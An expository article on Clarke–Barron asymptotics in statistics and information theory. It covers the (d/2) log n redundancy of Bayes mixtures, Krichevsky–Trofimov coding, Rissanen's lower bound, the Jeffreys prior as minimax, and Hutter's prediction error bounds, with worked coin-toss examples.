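# Clarke–Barron asymptotics of Bayes mixtures and their use in universal prediction

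## Bayes mixtures, redundancy and what was known before 1990

Clarke–Barron asymptotics, a result in statistics and information theory, describe how much a predictor loses by not knowing which model in a class generates the data. Such a predictor can average the forecasts of all the models, but will do somewhat worse than one that knows the true model. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that for a smooth class with $d$ real parameters, the total shortfall after $n$ independent observations is about $(d/2)\log n$ plus a constant. This shortfall is also the extra length of a file compressed without knowing the true model, so the result also applies to data compression.

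Most of the ingredients, including the leading term $(d/2)\log n$, were known before 1990. Logarithms below are natural and losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), unless bits are mentioned.

### The mixture and its loss

Take a class of candidate distributions $\nu$, each of which assigns a probability $\nu(x_{1:n})$ to every sequence $x_{1:n}$ of $n$ symbols. One of them, $\mu$, generates the data. The Bayes mixture $\xi$ is the average of the candidates under a prior. For a finite or countable class it is a sum, with positive weights $w_\nu$ that add up to 1:

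$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n}).$$

For a class with a continuous parameter $\theta$ the prior is a density $w(\theta)$, and the sum becomes an integral:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \int w(\theta)\, p_\theta(x_{1:n})\, d\theta.$$

The mixture's forecast probability for a next symbol is its probability for the sequence with that symbol added, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, writes this as a weighted average of the candidates' forecasts. After each symbol, a candidate's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that symbol and divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Suppose there are 100 candidate coins, with heads probabilities 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and each starts with weight 1%. The mixture's first forecast for heads is 1/2. If the toss comes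 up heads, the weight of the 0.995 coin rises to 1.99% and that of the 0.005 coin falls to 0.01%.

The measure of loss is logarithmic: a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened loses $\ln(1/p)$. The expected extra loss of $\xi$ over $\mu$ on the first $n$ symbols is the relative entropy

$$D_n = \mathbf{E}_\mu \ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})},$$

which is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions agree on sequences of length $n$. Both probabilities in the fraction are products of one-step conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns the products into sums. This gives the chain rule,

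$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}_\mu \ln \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before time $t$. Each term is the expected extra loss on a single forecast, so $D_n$ is a running total of forecasting losses. If it grows more slowly than $n$, the average extra loss per forecast goes to zero.

$D_n$ also measures excess code length. A binary code that a receiver can decode without separators between codewords must satisfy the Kraft inequality: the sum of $2^{-\ell(x)}$ over all messages $x$, where $\ell(x)$ is the length of the codeword in bits, is at most 1. The numbers $2^{-\ell(x)}$ therefore behave like probabilities. Conversely, any distribution $q$ yields a code with lengths $\log_2(1/q(x))$, rounded up. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, base their theory of model selection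 on this correspondence. If the data come from $\mu$ and the code comes from $\xi$, the expected excess length, which coding theorists call the redundancy, is $D_n$, apart from the rounding. Arithmetic coding, a practical method, encodes symbols one at a time from the conditional probabilities, and its expected length exceeds the theoretical limit by at most the redundancy plus two bits.

Redundancy is an average over sequences. Regret, a related quantity, compares the loss of $\xi$ on one particular sequence with that of whichever model in the class fits that sequence best in hindsight.

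### The bound for a countable class

With a countable class the analysis takes two lines. Every term in the sum that defines $\xi$ is nonnegative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for the true distribution:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x_{1:n}), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad D_n \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

This argument does not require independent observations or any structure in the class. If the true coin is one of the 100 candidates above, the total expected extra loss never exceeds $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits, however many tosses there are. By the chain rule, at most 460 forecasts in the infinite sequence can therefore have an expected extra loss of 0.01 nats or more.

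The truth need not be on the list either. Hutter points out that if some candidate $\nu$ lies close to $\mu$, the bound still holds with an added term for the distance between them:

$$D_n \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\nu} + \mathbf{E}_\mu \ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\nu(x_{1:n})}.$$

This version turns out to be the useful one for continuous classes.

### What goes wrong with a continuum

Suppose the bias of the coin can be any number between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. Each single value then has prior weight zero, so the bound above is $\ln(1/0)$, which is infinite.

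This is more than a defect of the proof, because the loss can grow without bound. With the uniform prior, the integral gives Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. For a two-headed coin, the successive forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Their product after $n$ tosses is $1/(n+1)$, so the loss is $\ln(n+1)$, or 9.2 nats after 10,000 tosses. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, note the general failure behind this example. A coin of bias $\theta_0$ produces, with probability 1, a sequence whose share of heads converges to exactly $\theta_0$, but the mixture gives the set of all such sequences probability zero. Therefore no positive constant $w$ can make $\xi \ge w\,\mu$ hold for every $n$.

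Still, $\ln(n+1)$ is a small loss for 10,000 forecasts. The reason it stays small is that a finite sample cannot tell neighbouring parameters apart, so the mixture gets useful help from all the models near the true one. How near they have to be depends on the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood:

$$J(\theta) = -\mathbf{E}_\theta\, \frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2} \ln p_\theta(x).$$

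With $d$ parameters it is a $d$-by-$d$ matrix of second derivatives. For a coin, with $x = 1$ for heads and $x = 0$ for tails, $\ln p_\theta(x) = x\ln\theta + (1-x)\ln(1-\theta)$. Differentiating twice, changing the sign and averaging gives $1/\theta + 1/(1-\theta)$, or

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The Fisher information $J$ is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with $\theta = 0.01$, so a shift of a given size in the bias is much easier to detect when $\theta$ is near 0 or 1. To second order, the relative entropy between the models at $\theta$ and $\theta + \delta$ is $\tfrac12 J\delta^2$ per observation, or $\tfrac12 nJ\delta^2$ for $n$ observations. This total stays below about one nat as long as $\delta$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{nJ}$, which is also the typical error of a good estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ observations. After 10,000 tosses, that error is 0.005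 for the fair coin and 0.001 for the coin with $\theta = 0.01$.

### Half a logarithm per parameter

So there is no point in specifying $\theta$ to a precision much finer than $n^{-1/2}$. In one dimension that leaves about $\sqrt n$ distinguishable values, and identifying one takes $\ln\sqrt n = \tfrac12 \ln n$ nats.

The biases of the 100 coins form a grid with spacing 0.01, so any bias between 0 and 1 lies within 0.005 of a candidate. Suppose the true coin is fair, which is as far from the grid as possible because 0.5 is halfway between 0.495 and 0.505. The mismatch adds $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.005^2 = 0.00005$ nats per toss. Over 10,000 tosses this is 0.5 nats, and Hutter's bound gives $D_n \le 4.6 + 0.5 = 5.1$. Over a million tosses the mismatch term alone reaches 50 nats, so the grid is far too coarse. A grid of 1,000 coins would lower the bound to $6.9 + 0.5 = 7.4$.

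In general, a grid of spacing $s$ gives the bound $\ln(1/s) + nJs^2/8$. The best spacing is $s = 2/\sqrt{nJ}$, which yields

$$D_n \lesssim \tfrac12 \ln n + \tfrac12 \ln J + \tfrac12 - \ln 2.$$

The Fisher information appears in the constant and remains there in the sharper analysis. The rest of the constant depends on the layout of the grid, which has to change with $n$.

A continuous prior avoids the redesign. Lattimore and Hutter explain the leading term by keeping only the part of the integral defining $\xi$ that lies in a cube of side $n^{-1/2}$ around the true parameter $\theta_0$. The likelihood is roughly constant inside this cube, which has prior mass of about $w(\theta_0)\,n^{-d/2}$. This mass replaces the missing weight $w_\mu$, and its negative logarithm is about $\ln(1/w(\theta_0)) + (d/2)\ln n$.

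The chain rule gives the same leading term by an argument that Barron and colleagues use to connect coding to estimation. After $t$ observations, a good estimate of a single parameter has variance of about $1/(tJ)$, where $J$ is the Fisher information. Substituting this variance for $\delta^2$ in $\tfrac12 J\delta^2$ gives an expected loss of $1/(2t)$ on the next forecast, because $J$ cancels. For $d$ parameters the loss is $d/(2t)$, and these terms sum to about $(d/2)\ln n$. To leading order, learning the parameters as the data arrive adds the same code length as transmitting rounded parameters in advance.

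### Krichevsky and Trofimov's code

By the early 1980s, coding theorists knew this rate for sources that emit independent symbols from a finite alphabet, and they had a simple code that attains it. Krichevsky and Trofimov (1981), in *The performance of universal encoding*, surveyed codes that work for a whole class of sources at once and judged the resulting redundancy "acceptably small". The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecasting rule adds one half to every count. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses it gives heads the probability $(k + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$, where Laplace's rule gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$. It is also a Bayes mixture, whose prior is a Dirichlet density with parameter 1/2 (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026, *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*). For a coin, this prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does.

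The add-one-half rule gives $n$ heads in a row a probability of about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$. On the two-headed coin, its loss therefore grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$, compared with $\ln n$ for the add-one rule. After 10,000 tosses the loss is 5.2 nats instead of 9.2.

An explicit bound covers every sequence and not just the average one. For an alphabet of $m$ symbols, *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) gives the regret of the rule as at most

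$$\frac{m-1}{2}\ln n + \ln m,$$

which for a coin and 10,000 tosses is 5.3 nats, so the two-headed coin is close to the worst case. An alphabet of $m$ symbols has $m-1$ free probabilities, and the leading term is again half a logarithm for each. Per symbol, the redundancy for a binary source is about $(\ln n)/(2n)$, a rate that *An Integral Representation of the Logarithmic Function with Applications in Information Theory* (2019) credits to Krichevsky and Trofimov and checks numerically: the computed redundancy follows nearly a straight line of slope 1/2.

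*About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets* (2014) recounts that the minimax redundancy, the smallest worst-case redundancy that any code can guarantee over the class, also grows like $\frac{m-1}{2}\log n$. No code therefore improves on this leading term in the worst case.

### Rissanen's lower bound

A minimax result concerns only the worst source, so it leaves open whether a code could have far lower redundancy on nearly all sources and do badly on a few. Jorma Rissanen ruled this out in 1984 for a much wider range of models than those with independent symbols. He assumed that the model's $d$ parameters can be estimated with errors that shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ and become normally distributed. Then for any code and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the redundancy is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\frac d2 \ln n$ for all parameter values outside a set whose volume goes to zero as $n$ grows.

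Some exceptions are unavoidable. A code built for the fair coin has no redundancy when the coin is fair. A mixture over all rational biases, which form a countable set of measure zero, has bounded redundancy at each of them.

The proof is a counting argument that divides the parameter space into about $n^{d/2}$ cells with sides of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the cells are a few standard errors wide and the true parameter is in the middle of one, most of the probability belongs to sequences whose best-fitting parameter falls in that cell. A code with small redundancy in a cell must therefore give that cell's sequences a substantial share of its total probability. Different cells have different sequences, and the total is at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, so only a limited number of cells can receive such a share. With one parameter and $n = 10{,}000$, there are roughly 100 cells. Halving the redundancy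 in a cell, from 4.6 to 2.3 nats, requires a share of about $e^{-2.3} = 1/10$, so a code can do this for at most about ten cells. With a million observations, a code can halve the redundancy in about 32 of 1,000 cells, and the fraction keeps falling as $n$ grows.

In the 1984 version, the exceptional set may change with $n$. Rissanen (1986), in *Stochastic complexity and modeling*, strengthened the conclusion, and later refinements showed that the parameters at which a code keeps beating the bound form a single set of volume zero. Barron and Hengartner (1998), in *Information theory and superefficiency*, use this form of the result to show that estimators can beat the usual accuracy limit only on a negligible set of parameters.

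### The missing constant

Together these results settled the leading term of the redundancy but left the terms after it largely undetermined. Rissanen's bound has a slack of $\varepsilon \ln n$, which eventually exceeds any constant, and the grid argument gives a constant that depends on the grid. For one parameter and 10,000 observations, the leading term is only 4.6 nats, so an unknown constant of one or two nats is a large part of the redundancy. The constant is also the only part the prior can affect at an interior parameter, since every smooth positive prior gives the same $(d/2)\ln n$ there. Its exact value for a general smooth class, as a function of the prior density and the true parameter, was still unknown.

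## The 1990 theorem, its proof and the choice of prior

Clarke and Barron's theorem supplies this constant. For $n$ independent observations from one distribution in a smooth class with $d$ parameters,

$$D_n = \frac d2 \ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac12 \ln\det J(\theta_0) + \ln\frac{1}{w(\theta_0)} + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a remainder that goes to zero as $n$ grows. The result goes back to Clarke (1989), in *Asymptotic cumulative risk and Bayes risk under entropy loss, with applications*, a doctoral thesis written under Barron. Krattenthaler and Slater, in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, quote it in this form and look for a counterpart in quantum information theory.

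The first term is the familiar half logarithm per parameter, less $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e) = 1.42$ nats per parameter. The second grows with the Fisher information, because more informative data leave fewer parameter values near $\theta_0$ that still predict well. The third is larger if the prior density near the truth is low. The last two terms combine into $\ln\big(\sqrt{\det J(\theta_0)}/w(\theta_0)\big)$, which does not depend on how the models are parametrized. If a statistician describes a coin by its odds instead of its bias, the forecasts are the same, so the ratio must be the same too, and it is because $\sqrt J$ and $w$ change by the same factor.

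The theorem requires a true parameter $\theta_0$ in the interior of the parameter space, a prior density that is positive and continuous there, and an invertible Fisher information matrix. The log-likelihood must also be smooth near $\theta_0$, with derivatives that are not too large on average. No parameter far from $\theta_0$ may give the same distribution as $\theta_0$, or one arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a coin has bias $\varphi^2$, and $\varphi$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$ with a uniform prior. Then $\varphi = 0.7$ and $\varphi = -0.7$ describe the same coin, so both neighbourhoods contribute equally to the mixture and the formula overstates the loss by $\ln 2$.

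### The upper bound, step by step

The 1990 paper also proves an upper bound, Theorem 2.3, under weaker conditions. The bound has $n/2\pi$ where the exact formula has $n/2\pi e$, so it is looser by $d/2$ nats. As Lattimore and Hutter restate the conditions, the prior must be continuous at $\theta_0$, and the relative entropy between the models at $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ must be twice differentiable at $\theta = \theta_0$ with zero first derivatives. The bound still holds if parameters far from $\theta_0$ give nearly the same distribution, because they can only lower the loss. The proof is short enough to give in full.

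Write $\Lambda_n(\theta) = \ln\big(p_{\theta_0}(x_{1:n})/p_\theta(x_{1:n})\big)$ for the log-likelihood ratio between the true parameter and another one. Dividing the mixture by the true distribution gives

$$D_n = \mathbf E\left[-\ln\int w(\theta)\,e^{-\Lambda_n(\theta)}\,d\theta\right].$$

The first step restricts the integral to a ball $N_n$ around $\theta_0$ with radius, say, $n^{-1/4}$. The integrand is positive, so this makes the integral smaller and the bound on $D_n$ larger.

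The second step moves the expectation inside. The expression in square brackets is a concave function of $\Lambda_n$, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The average of $\Lambda_n(\theta)$ is $n\,D(\theta_0\|\theta)$, where $D(\theta_0\|\theta)$ is the relative entropy for a single observation. Hence

$$D_n \le -\ln\int_{N_n} w(\theta)\,e^{-n D(\theta_0\|\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

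No randomness is left. The third step replaces $D(\theta_0\|\theta)$ by its second-order approximation, which for $d$ parameters is

$$D(\theta_0\|\theta) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}J(\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The ball shrinks, so the relative error of this approximation goes to zero, and $w(\theta)$ approaches $w(\theta_0)$ throughout the ball.

What remains is a Gaussian integral. The bell curve has a width of order $n^{-1/2}$, much less than the radius $n^{-1/4}$, so almost all of it lies inside the ball. Its integral over the whole space is $(2\pi/n)^{d/2}(\det J)^{-1/2}$. Multiplying by $w(\theta_0)$ and taking the negative logarithm gives

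$$D_n \le \frac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12\ln\det J(\theta_0) + \ln\frac1{w(\theta_0)} + o(1).$$

For a fair coin, 1,000 tosses and a uniform prior, the integral is $\sqrt{2\pi/4000} = 0.040$. The bound is $\ln(1/0.040) = 3.23$ nats, the same as if the fair coin had a weight of 4% in a countable list of candidates.

### The missing $d/2$

Jensen's inequality is the step that gives something away. It replaces the random curve $\Lambda_n$ by its average, a parabola whose lowest point is at $\theta_0$ and has height zero. On actual data the lowest point is at the best-fitting parameter $\hat\theta$, and it is below zero, because $\hat\theta$ fits the data better than the truth does:

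$$\Lambda_n(\theta) \approx \tfrac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}J(\theta-\hat\theta) \;-\; \tfrac n2(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}J(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

The first part gives the same Gaussian integral as before, but centred at $\hat\theta$. The second part does not depend on $\theta$, so it comes out of the integral. It increases the probability the mixture assigns to the data, because the mixture also puts weight on parameters that happen to fit them.

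The size of the bonus follows from the accuracy of $\hat\theta$, whose errors have covariance of about $J^{-1}/n$. The expected value of $n(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}J(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ is therefore about $d$, and the expected bonus is half of that, $d/2$. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, state the same result per observation, with the distribution at an efficient estimate having an expected relative entropy of $d/2n$ from the true one. Subtracting $d/2$ from the bound turns $\ln(n/2\pi)$ into $\ln(n/2\pi e)$.

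A proof of the exact formula has to show that data for which the parabola is a bad approximation do not, on average, improve the mixture's performance any further. This is why the exact theorem needs the extra conditions on derivatives and distant parameters. Clarke used Laplace integration, which approximates the integrand by a bell curve around its peak. This gives upper and lower bounds that converge to each other as $n$ grows and can be made to hold uniformly over compact sets of parameters.

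### A coin tossed 1,000 times

With $n = 1000$ and $d = 1$, the first term of the formula is 2.035 nats. A fair coin has Fisher information $J = 4$, which adds $\tfrac12\ln 4 = 0.693$, and a uniform prior has $w = 1$, which adds nothing. The total is 2.73 nats. At $\theta_0 = 0.1$, $J$ is 11.1 and the total rises to 3.24 nats.

We can check these figures exactly. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$, so $D_n$ is $\ln(n+1)$ minus the entropy of the binomial distribution. For the fair coin, this is $6.909 - 4.180 = 2.73$. The approximation is also usable for much smaller samples. With ten tosses, the formula gives 0.43 nats and the exact value is 0.52.

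The table compares the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det J}$. For a coin, the Jeffreys prior is $w(\theta) = 1/\big(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}\big)$. The ratio $\sqrt J/w$ equals $\pi$, so the formula gives $2.035 + \ln\pi = 3.18$ nats for every bias.

| True bias $\theta_0$ | Uniform prior, formula | Uniform prior, exact | Jeffreys prior, formula | Jeffreys prior, exact |
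|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| 0.1 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| 0.001 | 5.49 | 5.60 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| 0 | infinite | 6.91 | 3.18 (limit) | 4.03 |

At $\theta_0 = 0.001$, where 1,000 tosses produce one head on average, the errors are about a tenth of a nat and would vanish with more tosses. At $\theta_0 = 0$ the formula fails however many tosses there are. With the uniform prior the loss is $\ln(n+1)$, as it was for the two-headed coin. With the Jeffreys prior the loss grows at the right rate but stays $\tfrac12\ln(2e) = 0.85$ nats above the formula however large $n$ becomes. Half a nat of that gap is the missing bonus, because a coin that never lands heads always gives $\hat\theta = 0$, so the best fit is never better than the true parameter.

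### What the loss amounts to in use

The abstract of the 1990 paper lists consequences for density estimation, data compression, hypothesis testing and portfolio selection. The most direct is for compression. Coding 1,000 fair coin tosses with the uniform mixture takes on average 2.73 nats (3.9 bits) more than it would if the encoder knew the coin was fair.

In density estimation, the mixture's forecast for the next observation serves as an estimate of the unknown density. The average expected error of the first $n$ estimates is $D_n/n$, or about $(d/2n)\ln n$. This is larger than the $d/2n$ that Barron and Hengartner give for an efficient estimate from $n$ observations, because the average includes early estimates based on little data.

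Suppose a hypothesis test has a fair coin as the null and a coin of unknown bias as the alternative. The test can compare the probability of the data under the null with their probability under the mixture. If the true bias is 0.6, a tester who knew this would gather 0.0201 nats of evidence against the null per toss, or 20.1 nats over 1,000 tosses. Using the uniform mixture instead reduces the total by 2.7 nats, to 17.4. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) uses the asymptotics in this way and describes $(d/2)\log n$ as the evidence lost by not knowing the alternative. Its version of the formula omits the $2\pi e$, an error of 1.42 nats per parameter. The error doesn't affect the exponential rate at which the evidence grows, but it is about half of the 2.7 nats lost in this example.

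Portfolio selection works similarly. A gambler who bets on every toss at fixed odds, dividing all his capital between heads and tails in proportion to his forecast probabilities, ends up with exactly $\xi(x_{1:n})/\mu(x_{1:n})$ times the wealth of a rival who bets the same way using the true probabilities. With $D_n = 2.73$, this is about one fifteenth of the rival's wealth, as a geometric average over sequences. The total loss is large, but over 1,000 bets it is only 0.27% per bet. With stocks instead of coins, $D_n$ is an upper bound on the expected loss in log wealth.

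### The Jeffreys prior and the minimax redundancy

The table does not determine which prior to use, because the uniform prior gives lower redundancy for biases between about 0.114 and 0.886, and the Jeffreys prior gives lower redundancy outside that range. Clarke and Barron (1994), in *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk*, settled the choice for someone who wants to limit the worst-case redundancy.

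Average the formula for $D_n$ over parameters drawn from the prior $w$ itself. Let $K$ be a compact set in the interior of the parameter space, let $C = \int_K\sqrt{\det J(\theta)}\,d\theta$, and let $w_J = \sqrt{\det J}/C$ be the Jeffreys prior on $K$. Then

$$\int_K w(\theta)\,D_n(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \ln C - \int_K w(\theta)\ln\frac{w(\theta)}{w_J(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1).$$

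The left side is the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which is the average information the data provide about the parameter. The last integral is the relative entropy between $w$ and the Jeffreys prior, so it is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The Jeffreys prior therefore maximizes the mutual information, up to a remainder that tends to zero. For 1,000 coin tosses and biases between 0 and 1, the data provide 3.18 nats about the bias under the Jeffreys prior and 3.04 under the uniform prior.

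The factor $2\pi e$ can also be explained by writing the mutual information as the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posterior. After many observations the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance $J^{-1}/n$, and for one parameter a Gaussian with variance $1/(nJ)$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e/(nJ)\big)$. For parameter spaces that are not compact, Clarke's thesis uses the related fact that the Gaussian has the most entropy among distributions with a given variance. This puts an upper bound on the posterior's entropy and therefore a lower bound on the mutual information.

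The minimax redundancy follows from the same formula. For any code, the largest redundancy over $K$ is at least the average redundancy under the Jeffreys prior, and the Jeffreys mixture has the smallest such average. But the Jeffreys mixture has nearly the same redundancy at every interior parameter, so its largest redundancy is about equal to its average. No code can do better in the worst case by more than a vanishing amount, and the minimax redundancy is

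$$\frac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \ln\int_K\sqrt{\det J(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1).$$

The argument needs a small change at the edge of $K$, such as a prior that extends slightly beyond $K$, because the prior would otherwise cover only one side of a parameter on the edge. For a coin whose bias is known to be between 0.1 and 0.9, $C$ is 1.85 instead of $\pi$, and the minimax redundancy for 1,000 tosses is 2.65 nats instead of 3.18.

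Barron and colleagues connect this value to Shannon's theory of communication by treating the parameter as a message and the data as a noisy received signal. The largest possible mutual information between the two is the capacity of the channel. This capacity equals the minimax redundancy for every $n$, so a model class is harder to learn when its data can carry more information about the parameter.

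Lattimore and Hutter work out the prior for an alphabet of $d+1$ symbols. The determinant of the Fisher information is the product of the $1/\theta_k$, so the Jeffreys prior is the Dirichlet density that gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. The integral $C$ is $\pi^{(d+1)/2}/\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}2\big)$. For 10,000 independent letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the leading term $(d/2)\ln n$ is 115 nats, but the full formula gives 75. The upper bound from Theorem 2.3 is 87, so its slack of $d/2$ is no longer trivial with 25 parameters.

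Others had reached parts of this result earlier. Clarke and Ghosal credit Ibragimov and Hasminsky with showing in 1973 that the Jeffreys prior asymptotically maximizes the information. They treat the 1994 paper as the modern formulation. I. J. Good had concluded that the Jeffreys prior is minimax under relative entropy. According to Krattenthaler and Slater, he remarked in a review that Clarke and Barron had "presumably overlooked the reviewer's work". Berger, Bernardo and Sun describe Clarke and Barron's contribution as giving regularity conditions under which maximizing the information for all parameters jointly leads to the Jeffreys prior.

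"Least favorable" in the paper's title is a game theory term for the parameter distribution that makes the forecaster's average loss as large as possible. Here that distribution is the Jeffreys prior, which makes it a cautious choice for prediction rather than a neutral description of ignorance. A forecaster who has reason to think most coins are nearly fair will do better on average with a prior that reflects this. The argument is asymptotic, so it gives little guidance when there are few observations relative to the number of parameters.

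### Worst-case regret on individual sequences

The minimax redundancy limits an average over data generated by some model in the class. A stricter goal is to limit the regret on every sequence. Barron and colleagues describe Shtarkov's exact solution, which assigns each sequence the probability that its own best-fitting model gives it, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences. For 1,000 coin tosses the sum is about 40.3, so the regret is $\ln 40.3 = 3.70$ nats on every sequence. But the sum depends on $n$, so a forecaster must know the length of the sequence in advance, which is not necessary with a Bayes mixture that has a fixed prior.

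Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, asked when mixtures can match this performance. The target is

$$\frac d2\ln\frac n{2\pi} + \ln C,$$

or 3.68 nats for the coin. It exceeds the minimax redundancy by $d/2$, the average advantage of the best fit over the truth. Laplace integration around $\hat\theta$ gives the regret of the Jeffreys mixture as this target plus

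$$\frac12\ln\frac{\det\hat J(\hat\theta)}{\det J(\hat\theta)},$$

where $\hat J$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood on the actual sequence, divided by $n$, and $J$ is its expected value.

The extra term vanishes in exponential families, such as those for coin flips, Poisson counts and Gaussians, where the log-likelihood is linear in suitably chosen parameters apart from a normalizing term that does not involve the data. Differentiating twice removes the linear part, so the observed curvature at $\hat\theta$ always equals the expected curvature. The Jeffreys mixture is then asymptotically minimax for sequences whose best-fitting parameter lies in a compact set inside the parameter space.

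Near the boundary, the regret of the Jeffreys mixture exceeds the target even for coin flips. On 1,000 tails in a row its regret is 4.03 nats, which is $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ above the target, and the gap does not close as $n$ grows. Earlier work on finite alphabets corrected this by giving extra prior weight to parameters near the boundary. Takeuchi and Barron refine the correction by calculating how much of the Gaussian bell around $\hat\theta$ lies inside the parameter space. This share is nearly 1 in the interior and typically about one half at the boundary. For exponential families with one parameter, their modified prior attains the target over the whole parameter space.

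Outside exponential families the difficulty also arises in the interior. One example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with unknown centre $\theta$. Its Fisher information is 1/2. If all $n$ observations are equal, the observed curvature is 2, and the Jeffreys mixture has an excess regret of $\tfrac12\ln 4 = 0.69$ nats. Such sequences barely affect the redundancy because they are so improbable under every model in the class, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover them. Takeuchi and Barron found that no prior restricted to the original family attains the target in general.

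They enlarge the family by multiplying each density $p_\theta(x_{1:n})$ by $\exp\big(n\beta\cdot(\hat J(\theta)-J(\theta))\big)$ and renormalizing, where $\beta$ is a small matrix of additional parameters and the dot stands for the sum of products of matching entries. Most of the prior weight stays on the original family, at $\beta = 0$, and a small share goes to the new densities. This barely raises the regret on an ordinary sequence. If a sequence's curvature is far from its expected value, some of the new densities assign it a much higher probability than any original model does, which makes up for their small prior weight and brings the regret back down to the target.

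## Hutter's error bounds for continuous classes, 2003 to 2007

Redundancy measures loss in nats, but people who act on forecasts usually care about other losses, such as wrong guesses or lost money. Between 2003 and 2007 Marcus Hutter connected these losses to $D_n$, aiming to bound every kind of prediction error in terms of $D_n$ and then to bound $D_n$ for the class in question. For a countable class, $D_n$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. For a continuous class, he used Clarke and Barron's result.

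### From nats to wrong guesses

Let $s_t$ be the squared error of a single forecast, which is the sum over all symbols $x$ of $\big(\mu(x\mid x_{<t})-\xi(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2$. Hutter shows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E\,s_t \le D_n.$$

By the chain rule, it is enough to show that $s_t$ never exceeds the relative entropy of the same forecast. For a coin, let $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\xi$ give to heads. The claim is then

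$$2(y-z)^2 \le y\ln\frac yz + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}.$$

Both sides are zero at $z=y$. The derivative of the right side minus the left side, with respect to $z$, is $(z-y)\big(\tfrac{1}{z(1-z)}-4\big)$. The second factor is never negative, because $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4, so the difference grows as $z$ moves away from $y$. With a larger alphabet, we can merge the symbols whose probability $\xi$ overestimates into "heads" and the rest into "tails". Merging never increases the relative entropy and never reduces the squared error, so the inequality for the coin implies the general one.

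Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, extends this to decisions. A forecaster chooses an action at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, which depends on the action and the next symbol. Let $L_\xi$ be the total expected loss of a forecaster who always minimizes the expected loss under $\xi$, and $L_\mu$ that of an informed forecaster who uses $\mu$. Then

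$$0 \le L_\xi - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{D_n L_\mu}.$$

In one of Hutter's examples, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while sunglasses give a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8. An error in the forecast therefore increases the expected loss only if it moves the probability across this threshold.

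The proof is simplest when the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Each forecaster then guesses the symbol with the highest probability under $\mu$ or $\xi$. Suppose the two guesses differ, and the informed guess is more likely to be right by a margin $m$. For $\xi$ to rank the two symbols the other way round, its squared error must be at least $m^2/2$, so the margin is at most $\sqrt{2s_t}$. Let $Q_n$ be the expected number of steps at which the guesses differ. Summing the margins over these steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

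$$L_\xi - L_\mu \le \sqrt{2Q_nD_n}.$$

When two guesses differ, at least one is wrong, so $Q_n \le L_\xi+L_\mu$. Substituting this and solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives $L_\xi-L_\mu \le D_n+\sqrt{4L_\mu D_n+D_n^2}$, which is slightly tighter than the bound above.

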